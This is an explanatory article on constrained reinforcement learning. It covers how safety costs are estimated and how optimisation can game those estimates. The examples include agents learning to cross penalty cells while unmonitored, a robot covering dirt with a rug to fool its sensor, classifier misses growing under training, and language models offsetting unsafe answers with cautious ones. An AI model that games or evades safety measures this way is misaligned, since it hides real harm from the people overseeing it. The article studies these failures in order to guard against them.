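# Safety constraints measured on an agent's own trajectories, and how they can be gamed

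## How a safety constraint is measured while an agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate signal, called the cost, which marks safety violations, such as a robot entering a danger zone. The agent's expected cost must stay at or below a limit.

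Engineers have to estimate an expected cost because they can't observe it directly. They usually do this from violations in runs produced by the agent or an earlier version of it, so the agent's behaviour affects both its safety and the evidence about its safety. Training can then favour an agent whose violations are missing from the estimate over one that commits fewer violations. Gaming the estimate means that optimisation selects a behaviour because its estimated cost is lower than its true expected cost, or because the measured quantity leaves out violations that matter, whether or not the agent intends this.

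### States, actions and trajectories

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent feeds its current state into a policy, the policy returns an action, and the environment sends back an observation that the agent uses to work out its next state. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that much of the later work uses. For example, its simplest robot moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving, and has to reach a goal while staying out of circular hazards on the ground.

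The state is the robot's speed, heading, direction to the goal and distance from hazards at one moment, as measured by its sensors. The action is a pair of motor commands. The policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. At each step, the robot receives a reward, which is higher when it gets closer to the goal, and a cost, which is 1 if it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, which in these tasks lasts for an episode of 1,000 steps.

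Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$p(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state, $\pi$ is the policy, and $P$ describes how the environment moves from one state to the next. Training changes only $\pi$. Because $\pi$ appears in the product at every step, each policy update also changes which trajectories are likely, and therefore which data the agent generates.

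Cost is kept separate from reward because penalties for violations are hard to set. Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both problems with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1 the robot incurred huge costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

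### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal object behind all this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history. A CMDP consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities $P$, the starting distribution $\mu$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$. (There may be several costs, each with its own limit; one is enough here.) The expected discounted cost of a policy is

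$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

and $J_R(\pi)$ is the same expression with reward in place of cost. The task is to find the policy with the largest $J_R(\pi)$ among those that satisfy $J_C(\pi)\le d$.

$J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected cost, which is the average cost it would incur over unlimited runs in the stated environment. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 100 counts a little over a third as much as one at the start.

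A limit on expected cumulative cost is one of several ways to write a safety requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and rules that every step must obey. They count expected cumulative cost among the most popular because it is mathematically convenient. Cost has the same form as reward, so any algorithm that can maximise a reward can also maximise a reward minus some multiple of a cost. However, the constraint is soft. As Liu and colleagues point out, it permits visits to very costly states as long as they are improbable enough.

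### Two ways to lower the cost

The definition of $J_C$ adds up costs over time. Adding them up over states instead brings out something the time version hides. Define the discounted visitation distribution of a policy as

$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\Big[P(s_0=s\mid\pi)+\gamma\,P(s_1=s\mid\pi)+\gamma^2\,P(s_2=s\mid\pi)+\cdots\Big].$$

The state distribution $d^\pi$, which is unrelated to the limit $d$, gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares sum to one, because the weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

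Now let $c_\pi(s)$ be the average cost of one step from state $s$ when the policy picks the action. The expected cost at time $t$ is the sum over states of $P(s_t=s\mid\pi)\,c_\pi(s)$. Put that into $J_C$ and swap the order of the two sums:

$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_s\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)\Big]c_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,c_\pi(s).$$

The expected discounted cost equals the average cost under $d^\pi$, divided by $(1-\gamma)$. Achiam and colleagues state this identity for reward, and it also holds for cost, because cost has the same form.

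Each term in the sum has two factors, and the policy influences both. It can lower $c_\pi(s)$ by acting better in a given state, or lower $d^\pi(s)$ by visiting that state less. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, so that $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, and a robot spends 20% of its discounted time among hazards, touching one on half of those steps. Its average cost is 0.1 and its $J_C$ is 10. If the limit is 5, the robot can learn to steer better, so that it touches a hazard on only a quarter of the steps it spends among them, or it can steer as badly as before and spend half as much time there. Either change brings $J_C$ down to 5.

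A robot can legitimately violate the rule less often by going around hazards. But its trajectories now contain half as many steps among the hazards, so there is half as much evidence about how it behaves when it does end up there.

The identity also helps in interpreting published limits. Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted sum of costs over a 1,000-step episode to 25, which allows violations on 2.5% of the steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 25 on the discounted sum would allow an average cost of 0.25, or a violation during a quarter of the discounted time.

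### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty whose size they adjust as training goes on. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes such Lagrangian methods as dominant among approaches that learn without a model of the environment. They replace the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

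The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. At $\lambda=0.5$, one unit of cost cancels half a unit of reward. The common form of training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs. The result, $\hat J_C$, is the constraint estimate.
2. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, or with zero if that comes out negative. The penalty rises when the estimate is above the limit and falls when it is below.
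3. Adjust the policy slightly in the direction that increases reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a software library, gives typical values of 25 for the limit, 50 for the measured episode cost, 0.001 for the starting $\lambda$ and 0.035 for the step size $\eta$. The plain rule would add 0.035 × (50 − 25) to $\lambda$, raising it to 0.876. The library instead uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps so that the first is about the size of $\eta$ however large the violation, and $\lambda$ rises only to about 0.036. The policy update then scores each action by its reward advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state) minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage.

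Ray and colleagues tested PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without a Lagrangian penalty on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. On average, adding the penalty reduced the cost in excess of the limit to 2.6% of its level without the penalty, and the return to 24%.

This method controls the cost only loosely, because the cost tends to swing above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that $\lambda$ is in effect a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. $\lambda$ rises as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. It therefore keeps pushing the cost down, and starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. Eventually the cost overshoots again. Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by making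 $\lambda$ also respond to the current size of the violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation than either earlier method.

The multiplier can also adjust too slowly. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments on the circle task, a four-legged robot roughly satisfied its constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then shot up faster than the penalty could increase.

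The cost often misses the limit even at the end of training. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight tasks, with ten runs per setting, and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, the cost ended at 25.5 with both a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$ and the standard update, and at 30.8 with Stooke's version. On another task with the same limit, the cost with the fixed $\lambda$ ended at 4.8, so the agents were far more cautious than they had to be. Runs varied enough that a method can satisfy the limit on average and still produce individual agents that break it.

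### Why the level of the estimate matters

Every version of the update takes $\hat J_C$ as its input, so a better controller cannot correct an error in that estimate. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why estimation errors matter more for cost than for reward. Suppose two actions have true reward values of 10 and 8, and the agent estimates them at 15 and 13. Both estimates are 5 too high, but the agent still picks the better action because the ranking is right. Errors in the reward estimates do harm only when they differ between actions enough to change the ranking.

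The algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true expected cost is 27 and the estimate is 24, then $\lambda$ falls when it should rise, and the next policy update penalizes violations less than the last one did. Further training doesn't correct the error, because the standard update leaves a positive $\lambda$ unchanged only when the estimate equals the limit. If the estimate is always 3 too low and training converges with a positive $\lambda$, the log will show the constraint satisfied at a cost of 25 while the true cost is 28.

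A policy's penalty can therefore fall either because its true cost falls or because the estimate understates that cost by more, and the update to $\lambda$ is the same in both cases. The possible size of the understatement depends on where the estimate comes from.

### Where the estimate comes from

An on-policy estimate averages the costs in episodes that the current policy has just produced. After every update, it needs enough new episodes for violations to show up. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per batch for their simpler robots, which is only 30 episodes. They add that a learner that keeps no old data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

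A **cost critic** is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and predicts the discounted cost from there on if the agent follows its policy. It can learn off-policy, from stored steps that older versions of the policy produced, so the agent needs much less interaction with the environment. However, it needs data on the states and actions that the current policy would use, and its predictions can be biased. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, it underestimated the cost.

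**Reweighted logs.** Sometimes nobody can run the new policy, and the only data are logs from a different one, the behaviour policy. An analyst can then weight each logged step by how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it. This needs coverage, meaning that the log contains the states and actions the new policy would use. Where the log lacks them, the weight is undefined, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets it to zero by convention. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) proves that recovering a policy from well-behaved weights and a finite log can still return the wrong one, even with only two states and two actions. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) treats estimation error as inherent in judging a policy from another policy's data, so it constrains an upper bound on the cost.

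## What separates gaming the estimate from avoiding danger

A policy's true expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ and its constraint estimate $\hat J_C(\pi)$ rarely agree exactly. Call the difference the gap:

$$g(\pi)=J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi).$$

A positive gap means that the estimate is too low. When training replaces a policy $\pi$ with a new one $\pi'$, the estimate changes by

$$\hat J_C(\pi')-\hat J_C(\pi)=\big[J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\big]-\big[g(\pi')-g(\pi)\big].$$

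The estimate can therefore fall because the true cost falls or because the gap grows. In real avoidance, the true cost and the estimate fall together. For example, when the robot halves its time among hazards, its true cost drops from 10 to 5, and a good estimate drops too. Optimisation games the estimate when it favours a new policy because that policy widens the gap. If the estimate drops from 10 to 5 while the true cost drops only from 10 to 9, one unit of the improvement is avoidance and four are error. If the recorder misses some violations, $J_C$ must mean the cost that a complete record would show.

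*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in an experiment on language models. The researchers trained two models with rewards from Jev, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently rates some harmful responses as safe. Using another model as a reference, the researchers tracked these misses as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. If training reduces detected harm faster than missed harm, the first share rises even though missed harm has fallen. The paper counts this as an improvement and uses the term "escape" only when the second share rises.

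The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability directly as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In most of the 11, though, misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. Missed harm rose significantly in both runs where the reward was 1 for a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. These amounts are estimates, because the reference model may miss the same things as Jev. Human annotators found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and none of the other language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges caught more than one of them.

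### Why selection is enough

Gaming can happen without a plan, because the definition requires only a gap between the estimate and the actual danger, and a procedure that picks policies by their estimates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a procedure that involves no learning. A fixed language model produces $N$ responses to a prompt, a safety filter discards those it classes as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring response that remains. They call it safety hacking when the chosen response passes the filter but violates the true safety criterion.

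Suppose one response in a hundred is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model scores it above every safe response. The procedure picks such a response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. This probability rises from 63% with 100 samples to 99% with 500, even though the filter's error rate stays the same.

The effect was much smaller in their test on real models. They drew 256 responses to each of 714 prompts and used a separate classifier to decide which were truly unsafe. With one reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at $N=1$ to 13.4% at $N=256$. With another reward model and the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%. More selection increased the rate only when the reward model tended to rank violations the filter missed above safe responses. In constrained reinforcement learning, the danger is greatest where a violation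 also earns reward, as a shortcut through a hazard does.

Selection can do only limited damage if the error is small for every policy that the optimiser could pick. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the argument for a score $G_S$ that differs from the intended measure $G_H$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every policy. Let $\pi_S$ be the best policy by the score and $\pi_H$ the best by the intended measure. Then

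$$G_H(\pi_H)\le G_S(\pi_H)+\varepsilon\le G_S(\pi_S)+\varepsilon\le G_H(\pi_S)+2\varepsilon,$$

so choosing by the score loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The same reasoning for a constraint is shorter: if the gap is never more than $\varepsilon$, a policy whose estimate meets the limit $d$ has a true cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$. But the bound has to cover every candidate. An error that looks small on the policies someone has tested may be much larger on the ones that optimisation reaches.

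### A robot with two routes

Imagine a delivery robot that may have at most 0.02 collisions per episode. It has logs from two routes.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per episode | 8 | 10 |
| True collisions per episode | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Logged episodes | 1,000 | 20 |
| Expected collisions in the log | 10 | 0.6 |

The algorithm picks the route with the highest reward among those whose logged collision rate is within the limit. Route A will almost certainly qualify, because its log would need more than 20 collisions to exceed the limit. Route B should not qualify, since its true rate is one and a half times the limit. But if each episode has an independent 3% chance of a collision, the chance that all 20 logged episodes are collision-free is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. In that case, Route B's estimated collision rate is zero, and the algorithm chooses it for its higher reward.

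With 20 episodes, the estimate for Route B is always a multiple of 0.05, so it can't equal the true value of 0.03. A single collision puts it at 0.05 and rules the route out. The algorithm therefore chooses Route B only when the estimate is 0, which is 0.03 too low, even though the estimate is right on average across all possible logs.

Once the robot starts driving Route B, its own trajectories begin to correct the error. It will have its first collision after about 33 episodes on average, and it has only a 5% chance of getting through 100 without one. After 1,000 new episodes, the measured rate will be above the limit about 97% of the time. On-policy sampling does expose this kind of gaming, but the robot has roughly 30 collisions in the process.

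The opposite mistake can last longer. If a short log includes an unlucky collision on a safe route, the algorithm drops the route and collects no more data on it. Errors that persist this way make the robot too cautious, which lowers its reward but does no harm.

In several situations, further sampling would not expose the error on Route B. The robot may have only old logs to learn from. Engineers may stop training at the first clean batch, and a batch of 30 episodes on Route B is clean 40% of the time. Or the sensor may not register collisions on that route.

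The recorded cost may also fail to influence which actions the agent chooses. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which an agent picks actions using a learned model of rewards and costs. The cost limit is zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The model's training data did not include the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. The real cost is 1, so the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ rises. But the agent scores each action by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its predicted cost, so the unsafe action scores $1-\lambda\cdot 0=1$ and the safe action scores 0, however large $\lambda$ becomes. The recorded violation does not affect the agent's choice until someone retrains the cost model on it.

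### Can an unvisited state hurt anyone?

A good objection to treating thin evidence about danger as suspicious is that a policy cannot hurt anyone in states it never visits. The identity in the previous section supports this, since a state with $d^\pi(s)=0$ adds nothing to $J_C(\pi)$, no matter how badly the policy would act there. Similarly, people stay safe near cliffs mainly by keeping away from the edge, and nobody asks them to prove that they could walk along it. But the argument needs five premises to conclude from a clean record that a policy is safe.

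1. Use matches training, so that the policy meets the same situations in both.
2. The samples are sufficient to show how often the policy enters dangerous states.
3. The estimate played no part in selecting the policy.
4. The average cost is the quantity that matters.
5. The recorder catches every violation.

A robot arm that repeats one task inside a fence, with a reliable contact sensor and thousands of fresh test runs, comes close to meeting all five, so the objection is right for that machine. In other settings, any one of the five can fail while the other four hold.

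Two robots can each lower the cost measured in training from 10 to 5, one by steering better among hazards and the other by going there half as often. Suppose a blocked corridor then forces both to spend 40% of their discounted time among hazards. The robot that steers better touches a hazard on a quarter of those steps, for an expected cost of 10, while the other touches one on half of them, for an expected cost of 20. The estimate was accurate for the training conditions, but it could not be used to tell which robot would touch fewer hazards when the visited states changed.

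A finite log also can't show that a policy never visits a dangerous state. If a policy enters the state once in 200 episodes, a batch of 30 episodes will contain no visits 86% of the time, and its log will look the same as one from a policy that never enters it.

A clean record is weaker evidence when the estimate is used to choose the policy. Suppose the delivery robot has ten routes like Route B, each with a true rate of 0.03 and a log of 20 episodes. The probability that at least one log is clean is above 99.9%, and the algorithm will pick a route with a clean log. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) makes the same point about reweighted logs, that an estimator that is unbiased for a fixed policy can still mislead when the optimiser uses it to choose the policy. The paper also finds that holding back part of the data for validation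 is generally not enough.

A robot can meet an average limit of 25 violations per episode by completing 39 episodes without a violation and spending all 1,000 steps of another inside a hazard, since the average is then exactly 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that each trajectory stays within it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a violation is. A year's total may be the right measure of wear on a gearbox, but it is a poor measure of injuries.

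### Violations that never reach the record

The remaining premise, that the recorder catches every violation, needs more space because no amount of sampling can repair its failure. Let $o_\pi(s)$ be the share of the cost in state $s$ that the recorder catches when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The expected recorded cost is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,c_\pi(s)\,o_\pi(s).$$

The policy can lower the estimate by visiting dangerous states less often, by acting more safely in them, or by changing where or how it acts so that the recorder misses more of the harm. Only the first two reduce harm. If a robot averages 10 collisions per episode but learns to move so that its sensor misses half of them, the estimate will converge to 5 instead of 10, even with unlimited data.

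Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation with an easily fooled sensor. A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or put a rug over it, and the sensor score goes up either way. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered the dirt, scoring 24.0 on the sensor and delivering nothing to the bin. The other always delivered the dirt, scoring 23.9 and delivering an average of 3.6 units.

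Osei then trained an agent to maximise the sensor score, with some guidance towards the dirt and the bin. Its final policy covered two cells, delivered nothing and scored 23. A second agent had the same reward but was also penalised for covering dirt and for ending an episode holding dirt. It covered no cells, delivered two of the four units and also scored 23 on the sensor.

This is weak evidence about how well such costs work in general. Osei trained on one fixed layout and reports one final run per agent. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost. Even then, the agent finished with a total cost of 1 because it was still carrying a unit of dirt when time ran out.

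More importantly, Osei defined the cost with the exploit already in mind. In this grid, dirt can disappear from the sensor's view only if the robot delivers it, covers it, or picks it up and keeps it. Osei put a cost on the last two, and could therefore prove that the rise in the sensor score always equals the deliveries plus the cost. A designer who hadn't thought of the rug would not have put a cost on covering dirt, and could not have proved this.

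Designers who cannot list every exploit may still know when the recorder was not working. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by adding a second process, the monitor, to the usual environment. The environment produces a reward at every step, but the monitor determines whether the agent receives it or only a symbol meaning "not observed". The agent's actions can affect the monitor, for instance by switching a sensor on or moving out of its range. The agent's goal is still to maximise all the rewards, including those it does not observe. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. The spill is still undesirable, even though the robot gets no negative feedback.

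The simplest way for an algorithm to handle missing values is to count them as zero. In one example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent can go back and forth between two places, earning 2 in one direction and losing 10 in the other. It observes a reward only if it asks for monitoring on that step. If missing rewards count as zero, an agent that asks for monitoring only in the direction that earns 2 appears to earn 2 per round trip, when it really loses 8. Parisi and colleagues also trained agents this way on a small grid where some cells carried a penalty of 10. In all 100 repetitions, the agents learned to walk across the penalty cells unmonitored.

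Counting missing values as zero doesn't always drive an agent away from the monitor. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated plant-watering robot that mostly earned positive rewards. Because it was credited only for rewards the monitor recorded, it kept asking for monitoring despite a 0.2 penalty for each request. The incentive is reversed for safety costs. These are normally zero or more, so counting unrecorded costs as zero makes an unmonitored place look at least as safe as any monitored one.

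A better approach is to predict the missing value from steps where the monitor was working. If spilling water was bad on days when the owner was home, the model predicts that it is bad on other days too. Parisi and colleagues proved that this leads to the best policy in finite environments, provided that the monitor never reports a false value and the agent can eventually observe the reward for every state and action. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) applies a similar idea to costs, learning an unknown cost function from a person's or program's feedback on selected trajectories.

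The prediction can fail when some violations happen only in unmonitored places. Mohammedalamen and Bowling placed ordinary plants in both halves of a room and cacti only in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty, but the robot never received it. The model had learned that watering plants was good, and the robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Without cacti, the same method had worked almost equally well in both halves.

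Training 500 reward models and choosing a policy that scored well under the most pessimistic of them gave better results. In a garden whose unmonitored part contained unfamiliar plants, the ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode. The most cautious agent did so about a fifth as often, and it watered the standard plants more than the ordinary agent did. The method depends on the models' predictions differing for the unfamiliar plant. If all 500 share the same error, even the most pessimistic prediction will be wrong.

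Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, apply a stricter rule to rewards that the agent can never observe. Their agent is optimistic about an action while feedback might still arrive, but assumes the worst if it has tried the action many times and never seen the outcome. This guarantees the best result in the worst case, but the agent may give up actions that were harmless. Suppose a robot in a constrained problem has a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 5, and spends 10% of its discounted time out of the sensor's range. Counting every unseen step as a violation adds 10 to its estimated cost, so it fails the constraint even if it never touches a hazard.

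## Averages that can be met while violations continue

Even a perfect estimate can't show that a policy is safe if the quantity it estimates omits something relevant to safety. Suppose the recorder captures every violation and the data are unlimited, so the constraint estimate equals the true expected cost. That average can still fall while the policy behaves as badly as before in every dangerous state.

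To see how, divide the states into dangerous ones and the rest. If a policy spends a share $p$ of its time in dangerous states, at an average cost of $c_D$ per step there and $c_R$ elsewhere, its overall average cost is

$$\bar c=p\,c_D+(1-p)\,c_R.$$

With $c_D$ fixed, the policy can lower $p$ by adding harmless steps (dilution). If $p$ is a discounted share, the policy can also take its dangerous steps later, when they carry less weight (postponement). And if $c_R$ can be negative, harmless steps can cancel out harmful ones (compensation).

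### Dilution

A robot that commits 2 violations in 100 steps of work has a violation rate of 0.02 per step. If it then stands idle for 300 steps, the rate falls to 2/400, or 0.005. The idle time brings the robot under a limit of 0.01, although it has done the same work and caused the same harm.

Adding safe steps helps only when the limit applies to a rate, such as violations per step or per kilometre. If the limit applies to the total per episode, extra steps don't help because they leave the total unchanged. When every episode has a fixed length, as in Safety Gym, idle steps have to replace working steps. The robot then commits fewer violations per episode, but only because it does less, and its violations per completed delivery stay the same.

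Rates and totals can also rank the same policies differently. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and ended each episode when the robot arrived. On a humanoid task, their algorithm had the lowest cost per step of the methods they compared, but a higher cost per episode than several of them. They explain that the robot took more cautious routes around the hazards, which needed more steps. The robot may have been more cautious, but the lower cost per step is not evidence of that, because a longer route lowers it even if it prevents no violations.

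### Postponement

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 has a weight of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05. Twenty violations around step 300 therefore add about as much to the discounted sum $J_C$ as one at the start, and either would satisfy a limit of 1.

Delay alone gains the policy little, because rewards are usually discounted too. If a robot waits 300 steps before a rewarding but dangerous crossing, discounting reduces the weight of both the reward and the harm by 95%. Delay helps the policy when the reward comes early and the harm comes late. For example, a robot that overheats its motor finishes its deliveries sooner, and if the motor catches fire 300 steps later, the fire counts a twentieth as much as it would have at the start.

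Designers can leave the discount out of the cost, as Ray and colleagues did. Every step of the episode then counts equally, but nothing after the last step counts.

Discounting can also enter the training of chatbots. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) models a conversation as a discounted process with no fixed end, on the grounds that immediate outcomes typically matter more than distant ones. That is reasonable for helpfulness, but it can understate safety violations late in a conversation. If each turn is a step and $\gamma=0.99$, a dangerous answer at turn 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start, although a user could act on either.

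### Compensation

Two responses with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5. If the limit on the average is zero, the pair passes, even though the second response is unsafe because its cost is above zero. Adding another response with a cost of +5 would raise the average to exactly zero, so one very safe response can offset two unsafe ones.

A cost that counts violations can't go below zero, so a clean episode can offset at most the limit's worth of excess cost in other episodes. This is why the robot in the previous section needed 39 clean episodes to offset one spent entirely inside a hazard. If the limit is also zero, no violation can be offset, because non-negative numbers average zero only when they are all zero. Negative costs remove this restriction, and the lower the safest cases score, the more harmful the others can be without the average exceeding the limit.

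| What the limit applies to | Dilution | Postponement | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per step | Yes | No | Up to the limit |
| Total violations per episode | No | Only past the end of the episode | Up to the limit |
| Discounted total of violations | No | Yes | Up to the limit |
| Average of scores that can be negative | Yes | Only with discounting | Unbounded |

### Safety compensation in language models

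Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons of responses. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model trained on judgements of harmfulness and limits the average cost. Costs can be positive or negative, and a response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy even this average constraint.

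Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show what can go wrong when a model does satisfy it. They call a model $\pi$ "expected safe" if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le 0,$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal D$, $y$ is the model's response and $C$ is the cost. A model is "critically safe" if $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt in the dataset and every response the model gives. Every critically safe model is expected safe, but the −10 and +5 example shows that the reverse is false. Peng and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for the way safe responses offset unsafe ones.

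The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the model can't lower its average cost by seeking out harmless questions. It can only offset harmful answers to some prompts with very cautious answers to others.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, with five runs on each. On one set, the model's average cost was below zero before training, yet nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF does little for such a model, because when the estimated cost is already below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the updates concentrate on helpfulness. At the end of training under the constraint on expected cost, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

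Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$. The costs −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, whose average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. The rectified average can be zero only if every response is safe, so limiting it to zero amounts to requiring critical safety.

In each batch, RePO separates unsafe responses, whose cost is above zero, from safe ones. It uses the safe responses only to improve helpfulness, and for the unsafe ones it weighs helpfulness against $\lambda$ times the cost. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average rectified cost, and it never falls. In theory, the penalty must be able to grow without bound, but in the experiments $\lambda$ had a ceiling of 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the smaller Llama3.2-3B, so an unsafe response could still be helpful enough to outweigh its penalty.

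With RePO, only a few responses per batch were unsafe by the end of the Alpaca-7B runs. Peng and colleagues also compared finished models on test prompts:

| Model | Average cost | Unsafe, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
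| Llama3.2-3B before safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models satisfied the expected constraint by a wide margin, yet the cost model classified one model's responses as unsafe on 9.4% of the prompts and the other's on 23.3%. RePO more than halved both shares and left the models at least as helpful as they were before training.

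Rectification may not explain all of RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF. RePO also ended with lower average costs, and a penalty that never falls pushes costs down harder than one that does. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the published Safe RLHF model instead of training a new one. For Llama3.2-3B, they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a second judge, found many more unsafe responses, but mostly on prompts of a different kind from those used in training. It rated 94% of the responses from Alpaca-7B with RePO as safe on 100 test prompts from the collection used in training, but only 49% on a set about physical safety. A better way of combining costs can't make up for prompts missing from the training set.

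### The objection that enforcement on every response is brittle

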